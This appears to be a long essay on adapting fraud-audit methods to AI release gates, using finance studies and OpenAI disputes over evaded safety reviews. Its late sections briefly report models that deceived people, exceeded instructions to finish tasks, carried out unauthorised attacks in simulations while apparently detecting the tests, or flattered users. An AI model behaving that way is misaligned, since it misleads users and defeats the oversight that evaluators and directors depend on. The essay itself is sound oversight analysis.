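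An evaluator's silence is even weaker evidence. Auditors sometimes use negative confirmations, which ask for a reply only if the other party disagrees, and the PCAOB does not accept these alone as sufficient evidence. An evaluator's failure to object to a system card provides less evidence than a negative confirmation, because nobody asked the evaluator to report disagreements.

Outside evaluators often can't confirm which version they tested, because they reach the model over the internet and know only the name the developer gave it, which is little help if someone has relabelled the model. If the evaluator kept some of the model's answers, the auditor could compare them with the released model's answers, though any difference might come from a change in safeguards.

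Customers, like evaluators, are outsiders worth asking. For risky unusual transactions, the PCAOB suggests that auditors consider confirming the terms, including any oral side agreements they have reason to suspect. The customer that gave 40,000 employees access to Pellworth's model could tell the auditor whether anyone there considered this a small technical trial, and when the trial was due to end.

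Confirmation works well with banks because a bank keeps its own records and seldom depends on any one client. An AI evaluator may depend on a few developers for income, model access or both. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider what they know about an outsider's bias and willingness to respond. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships.

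An auditor should therefore read the evaluator's contract before relying on the evaluator's answer. If a confidentiality clause prevents a full reply, the developer can waive it for the auditor without letting the evaluator publish anything. If the developer refuses, it has limited the audit, and the auditor should tell the board. Even a full and honest reply shows only what the evaluator did and concluded, and the tests may have been poor.

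### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. The third person dismissed, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

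OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR.

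Constantin recounts later reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with two other critics of the company, Balesni also says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

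Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that she had been given the access for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes. The letter also says that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

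The public evidence does not settle the dispute, and both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send the evaluator something he has no permission to share. OpenAI has good reason to guard its model designs, and anyone worried about dangerous AI should want it to. The best evidence for either side may have been lost when the messages disappeared, although many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy. Neither account shows that an executive overrode a release gate.

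The effect on the remaining staff matters more to an auditor than the verdict. Korbak and colleagues, who are hardly neutral, believe that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. Nobody has published a survey, but the worry is reasonable, because staff who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell whether speaking frankly with an evaluator would break it too.

Even a modest amount of fear among staff could make an auditor much less likely to learn of an override. Suppose five people at Pellworth know about one, and each has an independent 30% chance of telling an auditor who asks. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If a colleague's dismissal halves each person's chance to 15%, the chance that at least one tells the auditor falls to about 56%. If all five would also make the same choice because they fear the same thing, it falls to 15%.

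Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. For an audit, the rules should be in writing before the first interview. They could name one channel in which staff may tell the auditor anything relevant, including trade secrets, and place the auditor under a strict duty of confidentiality. The company would promise not to punish anyone for what they said there, but could still punish leaks elsewhere. The channel should have a record that neither side can delete, to protect honest employees from false accusations and the company from real leaks. If the company wanted to dismiss an auditor's main contact, the board's safety committee should see the reasons first, and the auditor should be able to interview that person afterwards.

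Some employees will not trust even a protected channel and may prefer to send an anonymous tip. The IAASB suggests that auditors inspect a company's whistleblower files for complaints that nobody is investigating. A release auditor could compare those complaints with the objections listed in the chief executive's signed statement.

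## Evidence from finance on how well the procedures work

In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' survey *Occupational Fraud 2026*, tips uncovered 43% of fraud cases and external auditors uncovered 2%. The auditors' low share matters for adapting their procedures to AI releases, though it is weaker evidence against those procedures than it appears.

Nobody appears to have measured how often the three override tests alone catch a dishonest manager. Researchers have studied fraud cases, audit files and detection software instead, so the evidence on the tests is indirect.

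### Who uncovers fraud

ACFE analysed 2,402 cases that fraud examiners reported having investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In 90% of the cases, someone had stolen or misused an organisation's assets. Only 6% involved false financial statements, which are what external auditors mainly look for. External auditors uncovered 2% of the cases, a low figure mainly because most of the cases were thefts too small to matter to the accounts. If these percentages apply to the whole sample, auditors uncovered about 48 cases, and about 144 cases involved false statements. Auditors would then have uncovered at most a third of the false-statement cases, and probably less.

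Owners and executives made up 16% of the perpetrators. Their frauds ran for a median of 23 months and caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for ordinary employees. Senior people may be better at hiding fraud, or others may be slower to challenge them.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, looked only at large American companies, where the auditor's work matters more. They started with shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and removed those that courts dismissed or that settled for small sums, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed the fraud.

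Someone other than the company's managers or board revealed the fraud in 152 cases. Auditors revealed 10.5% of these, behind employees (17%), short sellers (14.5%; they profit when a share price falls), the media (13%) and industry regulators (13%).

Auditors had little to gain by exposing fraud. Half of those who did lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in some other way. Dyck and colleagues found no significant sign that auditors who exposed fraud won more new clients in return. Employees fared worse. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities significantly altered. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of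 the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

A developer that chooses, pays and can dismiss its own release auditor would give that auditor the same reasons to keep quiet.

The study's most encouraging finding is that auditors exposed 24% of the externally revealed frauds after mid-2002, up from 6% before. In October 2002 the American profession adopted SAS 99, the fraud standard from which the PCAOB's AS 2401 descends, so this is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of the override procedures. But other changes around that time could also explain the rise. In July, Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave independent directors the power to hire and fire auditors. Arthur Andersen had also just collapsed after the fraud at its client, the energy company Enron, which frightened the other audit firms. Dyck and colleagues say they cannot separate these causes. The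 auditors' share could also have risen because other people found fewer frauds, and the employees' share fell from 18% to 13%.

### Executives in the known cases

In *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010) identified 347 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had accused of fraudulent reporting. They found the companies by reading 1,759 enforcement releases that the SEC had issued from 1998 to 2007. COSO, a body sponsored by American accounting and finance associations, commissioned the study.

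The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases, the finance chief in 65%, and at least one of them in 89%, so it named both in about 48%. These figures are good support for the rule that auditors must always allow for override by top executives. They also suggest that requiring both executives' signatures would have given little protection in almost half the cases. A release gate that requires two executives to approve a model could fail in the same way.

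Virtually all of the companies had received a clean audit opinion on their last set of false statements. The rate is this high in large part because the researchers studied cases the SEC had pursued, which leaves out many of the auditors' successes. If an auditor finds a false entry in February and the company corrects it before publishing its accounts in March, there may be no false statement for the SEC to pursue. Even so, the median fraud in the sample lasted 24 months, so auditors usually had more than one chance to find it.

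The team also compared the accused companies with similar companies that the SEC had not accused. Some of the differences were small:

| Warning sign | Accused companies | Similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed a transaction with a related party | 79% | 71% |
| Changed auditors before or during the fraud | 26% | 12% |

If 10% of companies are committing fraud, the chance of fraud is only about 11% for a company that has disclosed a related-party transaction and about 19% for one that has changed auditors. An auditor would be right to look at both signs, but most companies with either one would be innocent.

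The formal features of company boards were hardly more informative. Audit committees in both groups had about three members and met nearly four times a year. A developer's board safety committee could have the right size, independence and meeting schedule and still miss an override.

This evidence has gaps. The SEC has limited resources and may favour cases it expects to win. Most of the accused neither admitted nor denied guilt. Only 61 of the 347 companies issued false statements for periods after 2002, so the study mostly describes audits from before the current override procedures. Beasley and colleagues warn against using it to judge the 2002 reforms.

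### The fraud that nobody found

Case files contain only detected frauds. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate how many frauds went undetected.

About a fifth of large American public companies had been Andersen clients. After the Enron scandal, these companies all had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers examined the companies closely. The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could have exposed these frauds but not prevented them.

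Suppose fraud was equally common among Andersen's former clients and other companies, but investigators exposed it at 9% of the former clients and 3% of the others. Ordinary scrutiny would then have missed at least two-thirds of the frauds. The share could be higher, because even the closer scrutiny of Andersen's former clients would not have found every fraud.

The researchers' best estimate is that ordinary scrutiny catches about 33% of frauds (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). For frauds that auditors exposed, the figure was 29%. They conclude that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, where "fraud" includes allegations that never reached a verdict.

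The estimate depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. Earlier research found no difference in how often the two groups had to correct their accounts, which supports the assumption. If Andersen did tolerate more fraud, ordinary scrutiny works better than the estimate suggests.

If the estimate is roughly right, some of the "similar companies" in the table above were probably committing fraud too, so the warning signs may be somewhat better than they look. The first auditors of AI releases would face the same difficulty if they tested their warning signs against releases that nobody had questioned.

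### What inspectors find in audit files

Inspectors can see whether auditors carried out the procedures at all. In a January 2025 paper on journal entries, PCAOB staff wrote that they continued to find "a large number of deficiencies" in this work. The paper covers firms that audit smaller public companies. Common failures included:

- not testing whether the list of journal entries was complete
- choosing criteria for suspicious entries, then examining none of the entries that met them, or only some, without a good reason
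- not explaining how the auditor had arrived at the criteria
- not learning how the company prepared its accounts and controlled its entries.

The second and most surprising failure is to flag suspicious entries and then not examine them. An auditor might search for entries that senior managers made late at night, get a list of 140, and file it without opening any contracts or invoices, even though the hard part, narrowing down a huge ledger, is already done. Perhaps the deadline was close, or the auditor expected every entry to have an innocent explanation. An auditor of AI releases with 60 flagged tickets could do the same, so it would be sensible to require a written reason for each flagged ticket that nobody examines. PCAOB staff describe a similar practice at some audit firms, which require a consultation if the team does not test every entry the software flags.

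In October 2022, the SEC's acting chief accountant said in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that inspectors consistently found weak responses to fraud risks, including too little journal-entry testing and auditors who only asked questions when they should have examined evidence. The statement also criticises auditors who begin discussions of fraud by listing what they are not required to do. It mentions tight deadlines, fee pressure, and staff evaluations that may discourage scepticism.

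These findings show that poor work is common enough to worry regulators, but not how common it is. PCAOB staff give no rates and do not explain how they chose the audits. If inspectors favour audits that look risky, as regulators often do, the typical audit may be better than the ones they see. A deficient audit doesn't mean that the company committed fraud. Inspectors also mostly judge what is in the file, so a well-documented test that had no chance of finding anything could pass.

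### False alarms and blind spots in data analysis

Software can search every entry in a ledger instead of a chosen few. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) reviews earlier attempts, including a 2010 study in which Debreceny and Gray tested the digits in journal entries against Benford's law. Under this law, about 30% of the numbers in many natural collections begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. An unusual pattern may mean that somebody invented the figures, or that the company charges many customers a standard fee of £45. The test has no obvious use for scores on a scale from 0 to 100, because even genuine scores need not follow Benford's law.

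False alarms are the main drawback of automated testing. In *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) generated 51,076 journal entries for an invented company and altered 573 of them to look anomalous. They applied four ordinary audit rules, which flagged the largest entries, large cash payments, late entries, and entries made at odd times. They then combined the rules with machine-learning software in two ways. The table shows the results for the software that found the most anomalies.

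| Method | Anomalies found | False alarms | False alarms per anomaly found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 573 | 10,019 | 17.5 |
| Only entries flagged by both the rules and the software | 554 | 1,214 | 2.2 |
| Software that uses the rules' results as an input | 573 | 1,881 | 3.3 |

If an auditor spent 15 minutes on each false alarm, the rules alone would waste about 2,500 hours, and the best combined method about 470. The perfect detection rate is misleading, however, because the researchers planted anomalies only among entries that the rules already flagged, so the rules could not miss any. The experiment is useful evidence about false alarms but provides almost no evidence about frauds that the rules do not anticipate.

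Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev tested for such blind spots. They planted five kinds of anomaly in the real ledgers of four companies and used nine detection programs to rank the entries by how suspicious they were. In the largest ledger, which had almost 280,000 entries, three programs each averaged 98 planted anomalies in their top 100. But about 96 of the 98 were of one kind, entries to an account that nobody had used before. Another program found only a third as many anomalies, but they covered several kinds.

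Learning from the auditor's answers did not fix this. On a separate, artificial ledger with eight kinds of anomaly, the researchers told a program after each review whether the entry was a real anomaly. The average number of anomalies found per 100 reviews rose from 40 to 68, but the average number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0, so the program was mostly finding more of the same kinds.

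The same could happen with release records. If the first override auditors discover is a reused form number, they may tune their software to find reused form numbers, find several more, and conclude that the software works, even though it might never flag a "technical trial" with 40,000 users. This is another reason to include a few randomly chosen tickets. Auditors should count the kinds of problem they find as well as the total number of problems.

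Planted anomalies are also easier to study than real fraud because the researcher decides what they look like, whereas a finance director committing fraud will try to make the entry look ordinary.

### Experiments with auditors

Researchers can study why auditors miss fraud by giving them invented files, choosing which files contain fraud, and changing one condition at a time. The SEC statement cites a 2020 paper by Bauer and colleagues for the finding that auditors' mindsets affect their ability to detect and respond to fraud risks. It also cites a 2000 study by Braun on how time pressure affects auditors' attention to possible signs of fraud in misstatements.

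Such experiments can separate causes that are mixed together in case files, but they leave out much of what makes fraud hard to report. Participants don't risk losing a client or have to argue with a finance director. They may also guess that the materials contain fraud because the study is about fraud.

An experiment on release audits would be fairly cheap. A developer could copy three months of release records, have an outsider plant ten overrides of different kinds, and give the copy to two audit teams, one with a week to work and the other with a month. The experiment would count the overrides each team found and its false alarms. It would not show how the teams would behave if the culprit were the chief executive who hired them, and the planted overrides would be only as hard to detect as the outsider could make them. Even so, it would provide better evidence than anyone now has on whether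 the warning signs proposed for AI releases work.

### Fraud that never happens

Auditors might prevent more fraud than they catch. A finance director who knows that auditors will examine late entries may decide not to make a fraudulent one, and no case file would record this. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge in their 2009 paper that their data cannot measure prevention.

Deterrence can make good auditors look worse. Suppose 100 managers are tempted to commit fraud. Fifty would use false journal entries, and auditors would catch 60% of those. The other fifty would use secret oral agreements, and auditors would catch 4%. If all of them went ahead, auditors would catch 32 of the 100 frauds. Now suppose the managers learn how well auditors test journal entries, and 40 of the first fifty give up. Auditors would then catch eight of the remaining 60 frauds. Their detection rate would fall from 32%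 to 13% because the tests deterred frauds they were likely to catch.

But if those 40 managers switched to oral agreements instead of giving up, 100 frauds would remain and auditors would catch about 10%. It would be hard to tell this from the first outcome by the detection rate alone, although the tests prevented 40 frauds in the first outcome and none in this one.

A low detection rate doesn't prove that the tests are useless, because they may deter override. But an auditor who explains every poor result by deterrence is making a claim that no detection rate could refute. Evidence of deterrence would have to come from changes in behaviour. For releases, a developer could check whether emergency waivers become rarer after it announces that an auditor will read them all, and whether people start using some other route more often at the same time.

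The tests may be worth their cost even if they deter little fraud. Dyck and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the whole Sarbanes-Oxley Act would pay for itself if it stopped about one fraud in ten from starting, but they did not show that it had. Beasley and colleagues thought penalties might not deter enough people, even though the SEC barred at least one person from running a public company in 47% of their cases and prosecutors indicted 21% of the chief executives. An executive who overrides an AI release gate may have much less to fear than the executives in those cases.

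### Whether poor execution explains the record

Defenders of the procedures can reply that auditors often do them badly, so a poor record is no reason to doubt the design. The inspection findings and the Andersen study support this. The Andersen study suggests that auditors exposed about 3.4 times as much fraud at former Andersen clients as they did under ordinary scrutiny. The same auditing standards applied to both groups, so more effort or more suspicion seems to have made a large difference.

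But the new auditors had other advantages. They had no earlier opinions of their own to defend, and they had just watched a major firm collapse. According to research that Dyck and colleagues cite, they also charged higher fees where Andersen had served the client for longer, and those fees probably paid for extra work. None of this shows that the three override tests uncovered the frauds, which the auditors could have found in other ways.

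For years, regulators have reported the same weaknesses in how auditors carry out these procedures. Some of the causes are built into the job. The client wants to finish quickly, and an auditor who exposes a fraud will often lose the client. An AI developer that copied the procedures and kept these incentives should expect similar weaknesses. It would probably gain more from changing who hires the auditor, and from bringing in a new one every few years, than from adding more tests.

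Even a diligent auditor could miss an override that began with an oral instruction. To find one, the auditor depends on an employee who is willing to talk.

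## Evidence from past disputes over AI releases

Several people who worked at OpenAI or sat on its board have described, some of them under oath, three occasions on which someone may have evaded a safety review or misled the people relying on it. No auditor examined these releases at the time, so any account of what the adapted procedures would have found is a guess, made with hindsight about where to look.

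Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI and was once its biggest donor. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, his lawyers spent much of their time on the honesty of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, so the verdict does not settle whether anyone evaded a safety review.

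The review in question belonged to the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the two companies established the board's processes in 2021 and defined capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment". Staff prepare detailed documents for each review, so an auditor should have had records to examine. The process may have been less orderly in practice. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. A looser process would have made it easier to be honestly mistaken about what the board had approved.

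### Three features and one approval

In the winter of 2022, before the public launch of GPT-4, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned, reportedly by asking for the documentation, that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. One of the unapproved features reportedly let customers train the model further for their own tasks (fine-tuning), and the other turned it into a personal assistant.

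Nobody appears to have published the approval documents or the minutes of the meeting, so outsiders must rely on what insiders told reporters. Altman may have known that his statement was false, or he may have repeated what a subordinate told him or treated a conditional approval as final. If he knew, this was override as defined earlier, because he misled the people who were supposed to oversee the release. Even if he did not, OpenAI had a weak control, because its directors relied on the chief executive's word when they could have read the approval documents.

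An auditor could have flagged the discrepancy without deciding which explanation was correct. Checking for the required approvals, as auditors do with an unusual transaction, would have exposed it either way. The auditor would have needed to get the decision on each feature, with its date and conditions, directly from the safety board, because an entry that read "GPT-4: approved" would have hidden the problem.

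The next step would be to check serving logs for whether either feature reached users before the safety board approved it. If neither did, the release gate worked and the false statement affected only what the directors believed.

### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft did so before the safety board had evaluated the model, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she thought OpenAI should set strong precedents before its models became more powerful.

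Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, which reported that Microsoft went ahead with the GPT-4 test in India after OpenAI had advised against it. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it.

Microsoft's account of its Bing chatbot test in India changed over time. In February 2023, after the new chatbot had alarmed American users, Semafor found complaints about the Indian test on a Microsoft forum. The chatbot had told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed". A Microsoft executive had said there was no such negative feedback, but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models".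 That could be true, but it leaves out which model was running two years later. A spokesman, Frank Shaw, told The New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam.

Microsoft's admission therefore establishes that GPT-4 was used, and Campbell's sworn testimony supports the claim that no review came first. It is not publicly known who at Microsoft decided to go ahead, or whether that person knew the model needed a review.

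Matching approvals against serving logs would probably have caught this, because it would have shown GPT-4 answering Bing users with no approval on file. But Microsoft held those logs, so an auditor working for OpenAI's directors would have needed a contractual right to see them. Asking Microsoft might have failed, since its spokesman gave a newspaper the wrong answer, perhaps because somebody had misinformed him. An auditor should ask the engineers who run the service to name the model that answered users on a given date, instead of asking them whether it was GPT-4.

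Four dates would settle most of what remains in dispute:

- when GPT-4 first answered a Bing user in India
- when the safety board approved that use, if it ever did
- when OpenAI advised Microsoft against the test
- when Altman learned that the test had gone ahead.

The last date matters most for judging OpenAI's management, and the published accounts are hard to reconcile. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft did not disclose the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time. If Altman knew nothing when the directors met, he had nothing to tell them. But somebody at OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and at least one person told McCauley about it. If Altman knew too, he left the directors unaware that a partner had bypassed a review they relied on. Requiring him to sign a statement listing every outside party with access and every departure from the review process would have forced him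 to report the test, deny knowing about it, or sign something false.

Microsoft could argue that a limited test is not a deployment, much as Google argued about its "experimental" model. Microsoft's description of the safety board makes that argument difficult, since putting a model into Bing seems to be what "downstream deployment" means. However, Microsoft published that description in October 2023, and an auditor would need to see the rules as they stood in 2022.

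### An exemption that the lawyer did not confirm

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified about a later model in a recorded deposition that the court heard on 6 May 2026. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No."

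Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. She testified that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were not the same thing". Kwon reportedly wrote to her that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. To be safe, she made sure the model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI was preparing to release in 2023, went through the safety board. An OpenAI representative has reportedly called the matter "not a big deal".

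The testimony is good evidence that the two men gave Murati different answers, but weaker evidence that Altman lied, because she could not know what he believed. If a lawyer tells a busy chief executive that no law requires a review, the chief executive may remember only that the model doesn't need one.

Murati may have been quick to see a muddle as a deception. She now runs a competing company, and she testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they dismissed him. She would probably have left that out if she had been trying to destroy his reputation.

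This case would be the hardest of the three for an auditor to find, because Murati's check worked. The model had its review, so the approval would match the serving logs and the dates would be in order. Nobody had entered the supposed exemption in any system. An auditor who tested only release records would have passed this release. To learn about the exemption, an auditor would have had to interview Murati or Kwon, or read their messages.

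A failed attempt to skip a review is still worth finding, because it is a near miss and helps the auditor decide which releases to examine next. If Altman honestly misunderstood Kwon, someone else might misunderstand Kwon next time and not check with him.

The simplest remedy would be a register of exemptions in which only the person who grants an exemption can record it. Murati could have looked for Kwon's entry, found none, and sent the model for review without having to question the chief executive's word. An auditor could later confirm the entries directly with each person named in the register. The register would most help junior staff. Murati was senior enough to check Altman's claim with the company's top lawyer, but an engineer who heard the same claim might have deployed the model.

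### How Altman and OpenAI's board replied

Altman testified on 12 May. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Musk's lawyer opened the cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so." He agreed that he had heard people call him deceptive. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) quotes him calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Neither outlet reports a specific answer to Murati's account of the exemption.

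Questions about character are of little use to an auditor, though they suit a lawyer addressing a jury. An auditor would have asked Altman who told him that the legal department had exempted the model, when, and in what words, and then asked Kwon the same questions.

OpenAI's fullest answer came from a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The directors had dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with them, then reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, commissioned the review. In a reply to Toner and McCauley, quoted in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, they write that the firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They say the firm rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had made replacing Altman necessary.

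WilmerHale had far better access than any journalist, so its conclusion about whether Altman had to go deserves some weight. But that conclusion doesn't settle whether his statement about the three features was accurate, since a reasonable director could think it was false and still think he should keep his job. OpenAI published no report, so outsiders can't tell what the lawyers made of the statement. Zvi Mowshowitz harshly criticises this omission in *OpenAI #16*. For an audit of releases, the directors should insist on a written finding for each disputed statement, including those the auditor could not resolve.

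The New Yorker's reporters, who interviewed more than a hundred people, did not find a single decisive piece of evidence either. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, one of them describes small incidents that together worried Altman's colleagues. An auditor looks for a similar pattern when reviewing past estimates. Altman's statement about the features, his silence about India and his statement about the exemption would all have made a safety review look more complete or less necessary than it was. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all three going this way would be one in eight.

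Even that modest figure overstates the evidence, because Altman's critics did not choose these incidents at random. Nobody would have recorded an error in the other direction, such as Altman telling the board that a feature was still waiting for approval when it had already been approved. To test for a pattern, an auditor would need all of his statements to the directors about safety approvals, including the correct ones. Complete board minutes might contain them.

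### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people used through ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging some of their worst ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI described how it made the decision in a post-mortem published in early May. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy before launch. It considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts but decided to release it, and later called that the wrong decision.

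By OpenAI's account, this was poor judgement, with no sign of override. The people who made the decision knew about the doubts and had the authority to reject them. An auditor looking for override should have reported none, even though the update did more visible harm than any of the three disputed incidents.

The auditor's one remaining check would have been to compare the testers' original comments with the summary that the decision-makers read, to see whether the testers' doubts had reached them unchanged. If somebody had cut the doubts, the case would look quite different. The public has only the company's own account of this, though the account is more believable because it embarrasses the company.

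A review of the estimates might have been more useful than a search for override. The A/B test measured whether users liked the new version. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well in the test. An auditor could have pointed out before the launch that the test was poor evidence against the testers' particular worry.

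Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good. The same decision could therefore count as override next time, because a manager who quietly shipped an update that testers had formally blocked would be evading a check that did not exist in April 2025.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model did poorly in alignment tests. It was more likely than its predecessors to deceive people and to exceed its instructions in order to finish a task. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the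 model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The decision hurt OpenAI. The news came out the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected cynics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems. A company that routinely ignored its own tests would seem to have little reason to make such a decision.

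The cancellation is still weak evidence about override, because OpenAI's leaders appear to have agreed with the test results. An auditor would need a case in which senior managers wanted to launch and the release gate stopped them. Perhaps OpenAI's executives did want to launch and gave in after an argument. An auditor could not tell from OpenAI's public explanation, and would need the drafts of the safety group's advice and the dates of the meetings.

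An auditor would also ask what "the bar" was and when OpenAI set it. Jackson reports that on the day the news broke, the UK AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, that model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, although it often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. The auditor should therefore apply the bar that stopped GPT-6.1 to GPT-6's pre-release scores. If GPT-6 passes, OpenAI probably applied the same standard to both models. If it fails, either OpenAI raised the bar after releasing GPT-6, which would be to its credit, or someone approved GPT-6 even though it fell short of the same bar.

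OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. The auditor should keep the full results for the cancelled model and repeat the same tests on its successors. If the developer changed the tests along with the model, nobody would know whether better results came from the new model or the new tests.

### How the cases came to light

Toner found the discrepancy over the three features by asking for documents, and Murati found the one over the exemption by comparing two people's answers. Both steps are among the easiest in an audit, and neither requires a ledger, special software or technical knowledge of the model. Auditors who follow ISA 240 already have to investigate conflicting answers.

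The other cases came to light differently. McCauley heard about India because an employee chose to tell her. Users noticed the change in GPT-4o within days, and OpenAI itself announced the cancellation of GPT-6.1. Nobody found these cases by analysing release records, but there is no sign that anybody was trying to, so they provide little evidence of how well such tests would work.

Publicly known disputes can't show that document requests and interviews catch most overrides, because overrides that leave a document may be more likely to become public. Suppose managers at several companies override 40 gates. In 20 cases, a document contradicts what the manager said, and each case has a 50% chance of becoming public. The other 20 rest on an unwritten oral instruction, and each has a 5% chance. On average, the public would learn of ten documented cases and one undocumented case. Someone who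 studied those 11 cases would find a contradicting document in ten of them, although half of all the overrides left none.

The cases also come almost entirely from OpenAI, which has had a public boardroom crisis, a lawsuit in which former executives had to answer questions under oath, and a number of critical former employees. Other developers may have had similar incidents that nobody has described in court. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Someone who counted only known disputes over safety reviews might rank xAI higher.

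Hindsight makes the procedures look more efficient than they would have been at the time. Suppose a developer's directors hear 100 statements a year that something has safety approval, and two of them are wrong. An auditor who checks ten at random has only about a 19% chance of finding at least one of them.

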